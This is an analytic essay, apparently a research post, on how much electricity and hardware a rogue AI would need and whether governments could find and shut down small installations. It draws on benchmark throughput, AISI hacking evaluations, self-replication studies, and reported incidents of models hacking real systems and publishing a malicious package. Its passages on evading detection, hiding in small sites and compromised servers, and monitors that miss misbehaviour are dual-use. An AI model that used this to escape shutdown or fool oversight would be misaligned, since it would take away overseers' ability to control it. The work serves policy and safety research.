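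A model's performance is only weak evidence of its size. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So 2.8 trillion weights are enough for near-frontier results on at least one test. But K3.1 Pro came only 13th among all models in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions with them go (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome). Better training could explain the gap to the leaders as easily as greater size could.

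A leading closed model might take up between 1.56 terabytes, the size of K3, and 10 terabytes, the size Wijk assumed in his calculation. Greenblatt guessed 5 terabytes. Ten terabytes would hold about 18 trillion weights at K3's precision, or 10 trillion at 8 bits per weight. Wijk and Greenblatt chose their figures in 2024 to explore what a rogue AI might need, so the upper end is an assumption and a closed model could exceed it.

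| Size of the weights | Where the figure comes from | B300 nodes | Maximum power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.56 terabytes | Kimi K3.1 Pro's files | 1 | 14 kilowatts |
| 5 terabytes | Greenblatt's guess | 3 | 42 kilowatts |
| 10 terabytes | Wijk's assumption | 5 | 70 kilowatts |

On H100s, the setups in the last two rows would need far more power. Greenblatt's 8 to 12 nodes would draw 82 to 122 kilowatts, and Wijk's 20 would draw 204. A leading closed model might therefore need about 15 to 200 kilowatts, with the lower half of that range more likely on new hardware. "A few kilowatts" is probably several times too low for such a model, and possibly fifty times too low.

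Companies often run their models on much larger systems than this. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 accelerators in one rack, and current AI racks use more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. At 288 gigabytes per accelerator, such a rack has about 20.7 terabytes of memory, twice Wijk's figure. A model that runs on a rack like this may therefore need only part of it.

The extra hardware is needed mainly to serve many customers. *Kimi K3*, the official instructions for running that model in the program vLLM, specifies at least eight GB300 accelerators to run it and several nodes to handle commercial traffic. Customers also want fast answers, and providing them reduces each accelerator's total output. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output per accelerator from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A rogue AI with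 no customers could do without most of this capacity, unless it needed to run thousands of agents at once or respond very quickly.

### Cooling at this scale

American air conditioners carry ratings in BTU (British thermal units) per hour. One kilowatt of heat is about 3,412 BTU per hour, so for a 10-kilowatt node:

10 × 3,412 ≈ 34,000 BTU per hour

Installers also measure cooling in tons, each equal to 12,000 BTU per hour. The node needs 2.8 tons, and a central air conditioner for a house typically provides 2 to 5. A B300 node at its 14-kilowatt maximum needs 4 tons. The desktop cluster gives off about 6,500 BTU per hour, which a small window unit can remove.

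Such machines still need cooling. The air in a closed room of 60 cubic meters (an assumed size) weighs about 72 kilograms, and warming it by one degree Celsius takes about 72 kilojoules. Ten kilowatts would heat it by around 8 degrees in the first minute. The walls and furniture would then slow the rise, but without some way to remove the heat, the accelerators would eventually throttle or shut down.

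A small installation outside a data center has no separate cooling plant that someone could target. The Brookhaven node depended on one because it was in a data center, where chilled water at 15.5°C ran through a heat exchanger in the door of its rack. In an ordinary building, the same amount of heat needs only standard air conditioning, which usually runs on the same electricity supply as the computers, so cutting that supply stops both.

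Cooling starts to matter more at the upper end of the range for closed models, where 70 kilowatts of heat requires about 20 tons of cooling, roughly the capacity of a large commercial rooftop unit. A full AI rack gives off even more heat in the space of a cabinet and depends on liquid cooling, so stopping the pumps becomes a real alternative to cutting the power.

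## What a system limited to a few kilowatts can do

A rogue AI that keeps one recent node running has computing hardware that draws at most about 14 kilowatts. How much it could do depends on how many tokens the node can process in a day and how many a harmful task takes. Measurements of both suggest that one node can run from a couple of agents to a few hundred. A large open model on one node could make about 40 attempts a day at a hacking exercise that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

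### One fast conversation or many slower ones

A node gets most of its output from batching, or working on many conversations at once. Batching raises total output because the chips read the weights once per step for the whole batch. But each conversation slows down, because every step takes more arithmetic and the chips also have to read each conversation's working memory.

Running GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, with ordinary batching instead of one conversation at a time cuts each conversation's speed to about a seventh but raises total output about sevenfold. SemiAnalysis tested the model on eight B200s with TileRT, a program that handles only one conversation at a time, and got 340 tokens per second, or 29 million a day if it never paused. A separate machine read the prompts. With ordinary batching, each conversation gets 50 tokens per second, and the figures in SemiAnalysis'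 *Running GLM-5 on B200* work out to about 214 million output tokens a day from eight of the same chips.

Batching helps less with a mixture-of-experts model when there are only a few conversations, because different tokens usually need different experts. If Kimi K3 chose its 16 experts per token at random, nine tokens would need about 134 experts in total, close to the 144 they would need with no overlap. With 384 tokens, the accelerators would read nearly all 896 experts, but each expert would serve about seven tokens on average.

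This may be partly why K3 supports so few agents at a good speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* gives about nine agents on B300s, probably on a single node, when each gets 57 tokens per second. The number drops to five at 105 tokens per second and to two at 154.

### Tokens per day

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, makes a good example because it fits on one B200 node. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 2,178 tokens per second per accelerator when each conversation gets 30 tokens per second. That counts input as well as output. The test used about 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so about a ninth of the total is new text:

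2,178 × 8 accelerators ÷ 9 ≈ 1,940 tokens of output per second

1,940 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 167 million tokens of output per day

At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 125 million words, or more than a thousand long novels. The node would draw at most 14.3 kilowatts.

Other measurements give daily totals of the same order of magnitude. Lambda, a company that rents out accelerators, measured 1,454 tokens of output per second from GLM-5.2 on one B200 node, or 126 million a day. Older H200 accelerators are much slower. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, GLM-5 processes 572 tokens per second on each H200, input included, compared with 2,792 on each B200. At that rate, an H200 node would produce about 44 million tokens of output a day. The eight desktop machines that ServeTheHome tested would produce about 100 million a day on less than 2 kilowatts, but with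 a much smaller model.

### From tokens to agents

If each agent writes 30 tokens per second without stopping, 1,940 tokens per second is enough for about 65 agents.

Real agents work in turns. The model writes something short, such as a command, and a tool carries it out. The software then sends the model the whole history again with the result added at the end. vLLM (2026) describes this pattern in AgentX, a test that SemiAnalysis built from recordings of real coding agents. The median turn has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, and the median session lasts 43 turns.

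More than 96% of the input is text that the server has already processed, and it can skip that text if the intermediate results are still in memory. Memory therefore often limits the number of agents more than arithmetic does. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran 384 agent sessions at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s, which had room for the intermediate results of about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session. Eight B200s, with room for about 22 million tokens, ran 196 sessions in that test, again about 112,000 tokens each. As SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains, beyond that point the server has to move results to its ordinary memory and back, and on H200s this made the delays unreasonable as the number of users grew.

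The number of agents per node depends heavily on the model. According to vLLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro runs about 21 agents per accelerator on GB300s, which are close relatives of the B300, at just under 60 tokens per second for each agent. Eight accelerators would run about 170 agents, compared with nine for K3.

The number of agents a system can run also depends on its chips. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a separate test with much shorter histories, averaging about 27,000 tokens. According to NVIDIA, one GB300 in a full rack can run 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at 30 tokens per second each, while an H200 can run 1.4, or about 11 per node. These figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup.

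The agents in these tests are also nearly always busy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the simulated tools take a median of about one second and never more than five. An agent barely uses the accelerators while it waits hours for someone to answer an email, and its history can be stored on disk, so a node could run many more agents of that kind.

Each agent accounts for about 36 watts when a node runs 384 of them, and 1.6 kilowatts when it runs nine. But the AI can't run a single agent on 36 watts, because the first agent needs a whole node and the next few hundred add almost nothing to the power it draws. A power cut that shuts down nine of every ten nodes would therefore leave the AI with a tenth of its agents, which could still be several hundred.

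### How many attempts at a long task

We also need to know whether the tokens are useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run one of the few long tasks with a published token budget. The task, called The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, and it allows a model 100 million tokens per attempt.

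Models improved quickly at this task in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open model that anyone can now download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average.

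The number of attempts a node could make depends on what the 100 million tokens include. AISI's testing software counts all tokens by default, not just the ones the model writes, so text that the model rereads every turn is counted every time. The cost of the runs suggests that nearly all of the budget is rereading. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. vLLM lists prices for the later Opus 5 of $0.50 per million tokens for reused input, $5 for new input and $25 for output. If the older models' prices were about the same, 100 million tokens of new input would have cost $500, so an $85 bill means at least 92% of the tokens were reused input.

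That is close to the pattern in AgentX, so AgentX speeds are a reasonable guide. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, K3 gets through 6,083 tokens per second per accelerator, rereading included, when each agent gets 50 tokens per second:

6,083 × 8 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 billion tokens per day

4.2 billion ÷ 100 million = 42 attempts per day

With nine agents working at once, each attempt would take about five hours. The table shows the same calculation for two other open models, using speeds from SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*. The MI355X is an AMD accelerator.

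| Model | Eight accelerators | Attempts per day | Result in AISI's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | B300 | 42 | Step 17 on average, finished 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | MI355X | 72 | Step 11 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 | about 500 | Got less far than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 |

If K3's true success rate is 10%, one node would finish the exercise about four times a day. Each attempt would use around 8 kilowatt-hours, so each success would take about 80 kilowatt-hours, a little under three days of electricity for an average American home. But ten attempts are far too few to estimate the rate precisely. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, or from one success every ten days to 19 a day.

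The estimate also depends on how much of each attempt is spent rereading text. If every token in an attempt were newly written, a node producing 167 million tokens a day would finish fewer than two attempts a day.

K3's node could make many more attempts at shorter tasks. AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens for each of its narrower hacking tasks, and the node could make nearly 1,700 attempts of that size in a day. Within that token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six tasks that AISI thinks would take an expert eight hours or more, but it isn't clear that K3 could do the same.

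DeepSeek V4 Pro could try The Last Ones about 12 times as often as K3, but the extra attempts won't help if it always gets stuck at the same step. On a separate test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

The exercise is also easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers made sure a route through exists. With 42 independent attempts at 10% each, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. Against a real company, the first few failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker could try 42 different companies instead, and some would probably have weak security. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it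 access.

### Does the tested model fit on the node?

K3 fits on one B300 node, but on B200s it would need two nodes and up to 29 kilowatts. QuantTrio's compressed version of K3 needs only one H200 node, but AISI's results may not apply to it.

One can only guess how much hardware the closed models that do best on the exercise would need. Quilici and colleagues put K3 in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. If they are right, a stolen copy of Mythos might run on a single B300 node. At K3's speed and a 60% success rate, it would finish the exercise about 25 times a day. If Mythos instead took up Wijk's figure of 10 terabytes, it would need five nodes and would probably run more slowly on each.

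AI systems that run on a given amount of power are also quickly becoming more capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed models by six to ten months. K3.1 Pro may well do better than K3 on the same 14 kilowatts. A one-node limit that seems safe this year could therefore be much less safe next year.

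### Tasks that need more than one node

However, models often do better when they can spend more tokens on a problem, so a rogue AI with too little power to generate many tokens might fail at the tasks people worry about most.

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested how the token budget affects success on cyber tasks and described the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and a tool that condensed the history to fit in the model's context. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million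 tokens.

When a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of the tokens it uses, each equal gain requires multiplying the tokens by the same factor, which is difficult for a system short of power. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 percentage points for 25 times the tokens. If the same pattern continued, which is a big assumption, the model would need 1.25 billion tokens to reach 55% and about 31 billion to reach 80%.

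Each of the nine K3 agents on a B300 node uses about 470 million tokens a day. At that rate, an agent would use 1.25 billion tokens in less than three days, but would need more than two months to use 31 billion. If the node ran only two agents, each would run faster and could use 31 billion tokens in about six weeks.

More electricity would help only if the AI could divide up the work. A single chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, can't go much faster on a thousand nodes than on one. But if the task is to search a large amount of software for flaws, or to try many approaches and keep the best, a thousand nodes could finish in an hour what would take one node six weeks. A power cap is therefore most effective against work that the AI can split up and has to finish by a deadline, and much less effective against work that can wait.

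It isn't clear how far the logarithmic pattern extends. AISI's evidence comes from hacking tasks, and it notes that results from METR, another organization that tests AI agents, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. Even in hacking, extra tokens stop being worthwhile at some point. AISI and Irregular found that the average cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again, because long runs include more agents that have made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. An AI with only one node would often do better to give up on a long run and start again.

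A power cap restrains a system that is already running. It limits the number of agents, and it probably puts some of the hardest tasks out of reach or delays them by weeks or months, though the exercise that K3 finished was not one of those tasks. How much protection this gives depends on whether the worst things a rogue AI might do are among them.

### Activities by power

The next table lists the estimated power needed for several kinds of activity. Unless noted otherwise, the figures use manufacturers' maximum ratings and leave out cooling.

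| Activity | Approximate power | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One persistent agent, 397-billion-weight model on four desktops | under 1 kilowatt | Calculated from the ratings of the power adapters |
| One persistent agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro | up to 14 kilowatts | Calculated from the rating of one B300 node |
| Sustained intrusion, nine K3 agents | up to 14 kilowatts | Calculated from measured speed and the node's rating |
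| Sustained fraud by text message | 1 to 14 kilowatts | Guessed |
| 5,000 parallel agents, newest racks, short histories | 80 kilowatts, accelerators only | Measured per agent, then scaled up |
| 5,000 parallel agents, long histories | 0.4 to 8 megawatts | Calculated; low end DeepSeek V4 Pro, high end K3 |
| Large-scale research experiments | 2 megawatts or more | Guessed from one company's test machines |

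The figure for fraud is a guess because nobody seems to have measured it, but it is unlikely to be high. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules of accelerator energy for an average chat reply. At that rate, one kilowatt-hour is enough for about 38,000 replies, or 760 fraudulent conversations if each took 50 replies. A larger model might be more persuasive and would use more energy, but a fraud operation would probably run short of usable accounts and ways to collect the money long before it ran short of electricity.

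Running thousands of agents in parallel takes far more than a few kilowatts. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test would need about 7 nodes and 100 kilowatts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the speed vLLM measured. On K3 they would need about 130 nodes and nearly 2 megawatts. Older chips need much more power, even for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By NVIDIA's figures, a megawatt supports about 2,600 agents on the H200, counting only the accelerators, compared with 61,400 on the GB300.

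The estimate of the power needed for research comes from AgentX. Quilici and colleagues run its full set of tests continuously on more than 1,000 chips, which draw about 2 megawatts, or about 140 times the maximum power of one B300 node. The tests only measure how fast finished models run, and research that involved training models could need far more power.

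## Whether small installations can be found and cut off

Anyone standing next to a node can turn it off, but a government trying to stop a rogue AI has to find the node first. How hard that is depends mostly on whose hardware the AI is using. It could be running in its developer's data center, on machines rented from a cloud company, on hijacked computers, or on a private owner's hardware.

### In the developer's data center

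The developer's engineers can stop the software that runs the model, and if that fails, the data center's operator can switch off the servers. The developer and the operator are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing capacity from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government that wanted to stop a model might therefore need one company to identify the machines and another to turn them off.

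Both companies also have to notice that something has gone wrong, which can take much longer than the shutdown. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up a partner company's test environment had left it online.

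The exercises ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and in these three incidents no model copied itself anywhere else. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In every run, a single copy of the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. If Anthropic had stopped that copy partway through, the break-in would have stopped too.

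Some of the effects would have continued, though. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. Turning off the model a minute after the upload wouldn't have removed the package. But the shutdown would have stopped the model from using credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

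Anthropic found out too late for a shutdown to matter. The longest run lasted about a day and a half, but the company didn't find one January incident until August. It found the other three in July, the day after it started looking, and it only started looking because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic has since built live monitors that reliably catch this kind of behavior in its tests. It also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

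A government that didn't want to rely on the developer could put its own power meter on the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal that a site was training a model. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls with every iteration. In simulations, software that tracked this rhythm caught at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to be doing only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The software needs only two meter readings a second.

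They also simulated operators who tried to disguise the training. The most effective strategy hid it in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings revealed at least 87% of those runs. Such readings could be very useful for enforcing limits on training at known sites. They would probably do little against a rogue AI that was only running, since its power use would look like that of the ordinary inference around it.

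### On rented cloud machines

A cloud company can shut down one customer's machines remotely and leave the rest of the building running. It knows where its hardware is, but it has to work out which customer is the AI or is renting for it. This is why Barnett and colleagues want cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found identity checks on cloud customers in only two.

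The size of the rental bill might help reveal a rogue AI, but only if the model is large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rents of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s and $1 to $2 for one A100, an older accelerator. At those prices, the 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3 would cost between $700,000 and $1.1 million a year. A small model on one A100 would cost $9,000 to $18,000 a year, which is unlikely to attract attention.

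Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites on its map held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. The world total at the end of 2025 was around 20 million H100-equivalents, which would give the average site on the map about 100,000. The true average is probably higher because capacity has grown since then.

On the same basis, the other 56% is about 11 million H100-equivalents. Most of this capacity isn't secret. Epoch AI identifies sites from satellite images and permits, and the gap exists partly because that work is incomplete. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that its data had only 15% coverage.

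It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

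If those million chips were all H100s, they could run about 31,000 copies of Kimi K3. They would draw up to 1,300 megawatts, more than the computing equipment at New Carlisle, but nobody could cut them all off in one place. The figure of 31,000 copies is a very generous upper limit, because most of the untraced chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses that would notice if someone else were using them.

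A search that covered only the famous AI companies would also miss much of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most capacity had less than half of the total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems for tasks like recommending videos, so a rogue AI that rented a few nodes would be one small customer among many.

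### On other people's compromised computers

An AI might also break into other people's computers. The owner of an infected machine can disconnect it without anyone's permission, but first has to know it's infected. An outsider who cut the electricity instead could easily do more harm than good, because the machine might be in a hospital or factory that depends on the same supply.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested part of this scenario in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked 32 AI systems, built on downloadable models from companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, to create a separate, working copy of themselves on a machine they could already use. Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% of tries for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion.

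Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models because a system built on a closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, can copy its own software to another computer, but the copy still sends every request to OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI turns off those servers or their power is cut, the original and the copy both stop. To survive a shutdown at its developer, a rogue AI would need a copy of its weights somewhere else.

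RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, splits replication into separate skills, such as obtaining resources and getting the weights out of a developer's systems. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, judged Pan and colleagues' results weak evidence that AI systems can replicate by themselves, and Black and colleagues' results weak evidence that they can't. Neither study had an AI keep itself running while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

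Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, added the break-in by requiring models to find a security flaw in another machine, use it to get in, and install a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model doing the work | Released weights | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100 | Yes | 16 of 48 (33%) |
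| Qwen3.5-122B, on two H100s | Yes | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Some models often refused, including the larger Qwen model, which did so in 77 of its 124 runs. The two closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their results show how well they could install a model, but not that they could escape. Progress was still fast. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in 6% of runs.

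Air and colleagues also let the smaller Qwen model spread on its own across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It reached the last one in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The machines belonged to three providers, so turning off every copy would have required all three to cooperate, and perhaps several governments as well.

The targets were much easier to attack than a well-run company's servers. Each had a single, simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, such as intrusion detection. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Each machine had accelerators with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

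Their figures on speed support the same conclusion. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A population of copies that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours, but only if there were a million vulnerable servers with the right hardware. The AI would therefore run out of targets long before companies typically detect an intrusion.

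Success also became less likely further along the chain. In the controlled tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. With one try at each, it would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts. A real AI could keep trying, but every failure would give the defenders another chance to notice it.

The least capable models could probably spread most widely this way. The larger Qwen model's files take up about 119 gigabytes, and Kimi K3's take up 13 times as much. A frontier model could run on far fewer machines, and the owners of such expensive machines have a good reason to watch how they are used.

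None of this shows whether a model would try without being told to. Air and colleagues gave theirs explicit instructions, and they note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests.

### On privately held hardware

If the AI runs on accelerators in a private building, the local utility can cut off the electricity or the police can go in and switch off the machines, but either would need to know the address.

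Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a computing site must be to go unnoticed from the outside. In satellite images, the main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

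A program by Joshua Clymer searches satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records aren't much more helpful for finding small sites, because a steady load of 100 kilowatts is normal for a mid-size business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would require governments to find and register AI chips, and estimate how long this would take for clusters of different sizes. The power figures below are rounded.

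| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders recognize the site? | When governments would have registered such clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | With difficulty | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | No | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1 kilowatt | No | Never |

The third column assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think governments could rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But they say the 10-megawatt limit rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

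When looking for small clusters, it makes more sense to track the chips than to search for the building. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips from production onwards. The supply chain makes this easier because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that accelerators need. A government that controlled sales from the factory onwards could know where most new chips went.

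Chips already in circulation are harder to find. For clusters of about 16 chips, Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to rely mainly on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over or store their chips, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market. They assign no role to satellites or electricity monitoring at that size. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the sales records have large gaps.

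### Illegal cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Governments already have some experience searching for small computing installations. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers around the clock, and some steal electricity because it is one of their main costs. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises where miners stole power between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of at least 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion).

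Malaysian police seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports 629 arrests. The raids averaged 25 machines each. If each machine drew 3 kilowatts, a typical figure for recent models, the average raid shut down about 75 kilowatts, about as much as seven nodes of eight H100s use.

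Some of the sites were smaller. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes raids on four premises where police seized 71 machines after about a month of mining. At 3 kilowatts each, the machines would draw around 50 kilowatts per site. So authorities can find installations far too small to recognize by satellite, at least when they have some other clue.

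They haven't ended the practice, however. In May 2026 a deputy energy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). Losses averaged about 800 million a year from 2020 to August 2025, so years of raids seem to have made little difference. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, 700 million ringgit would pay for about 160 megawatts of continuous mining.

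In the state of Melaka, the utility detected 85 cases in 2025, up from 30 in 2024 (Bernama, *Bitcoin Mining*, 2026). Better detection could explain part of the increase, but the state official who announced the figures thought mining was becoming more active. The raids continued in November 2026, when police seized another 48 machines (Astro Awani, *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*).

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world total fell to zero that July but was back to about a fifth by January 2022. The estimates depend on where miners' internet connections appear to be, so both the fall and the recovery may look sharper than they were. In Iran, which licenses miners, President Hassan Rouhani said in May 2021 that about 85% of mining was unlicensed.

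A rogue AI differs from a miner in ways that could make it either easier or harder to find. The Malaysian miners were detectable because they stole electricity. A utility can compare the electricity it sends to an area with what its customers pay for, and a site with an ordinary, paid-for connection doesn't create that discrepancy. Miners also need many machines to make much money, whereas a rogue AI might need only one node. A node of eight B300s draws about as much power as five mining machines, far fewer than in the average raid.

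However, Malaysia was trying to reduce theft and did not need to find every miner. A government that thought a dangerous AI was loose would probably search much harder, and would have records of chip sales to work from. Still, Malaysia's experience fits Wijk's view that eliminating every copy would be very difficult. It gives less support to his view that limiting the scale is certainly possible, since the losses barely fell.

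### Where monitoring and disconnection rules begin

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, any connected group of AI chips would have to be in a monitored facility if it had more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s draw up to 11.2 kilowatts on their own, and the two complete NVIDIA nodes that hold them draw up to 20.4. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists would ever spend.

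Hardware under this limit could run quite capable models. It couldn't run Kimi K3 in its standard form, but the Japanese hospital's server and the cluster of eight desktop machines, which both run earlier Kimi models, would be under the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might eventually have to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. Even then, the node of eight H100s that runs the 397-billion-weight Qwen model would be at the limit, not above it.

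The limit isn't really meant to stop anyone from running a model. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to prevent people from using models whose weights are already public. They chose 16 H100s mainly to make unmonitored training slow. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit. If the chips achieve half of their theoretical speed:

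16 × 989 trillion × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

The treaty would require monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would take these chips about a week, and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would take two years. These limits would be a real obstacle to training a large model on unregistered hardware, but an AI that only needed to run could do so indefinitely without reaching them.

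Existing law on disconnecting electricity customers deals with much larger sites. In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. These sites must have equipment that lets the grid operator have their supply reduced or cut during electricity shortages. The law is meant to protect the grid, but the same equipment would make it easier to shut down a large data center quickly.

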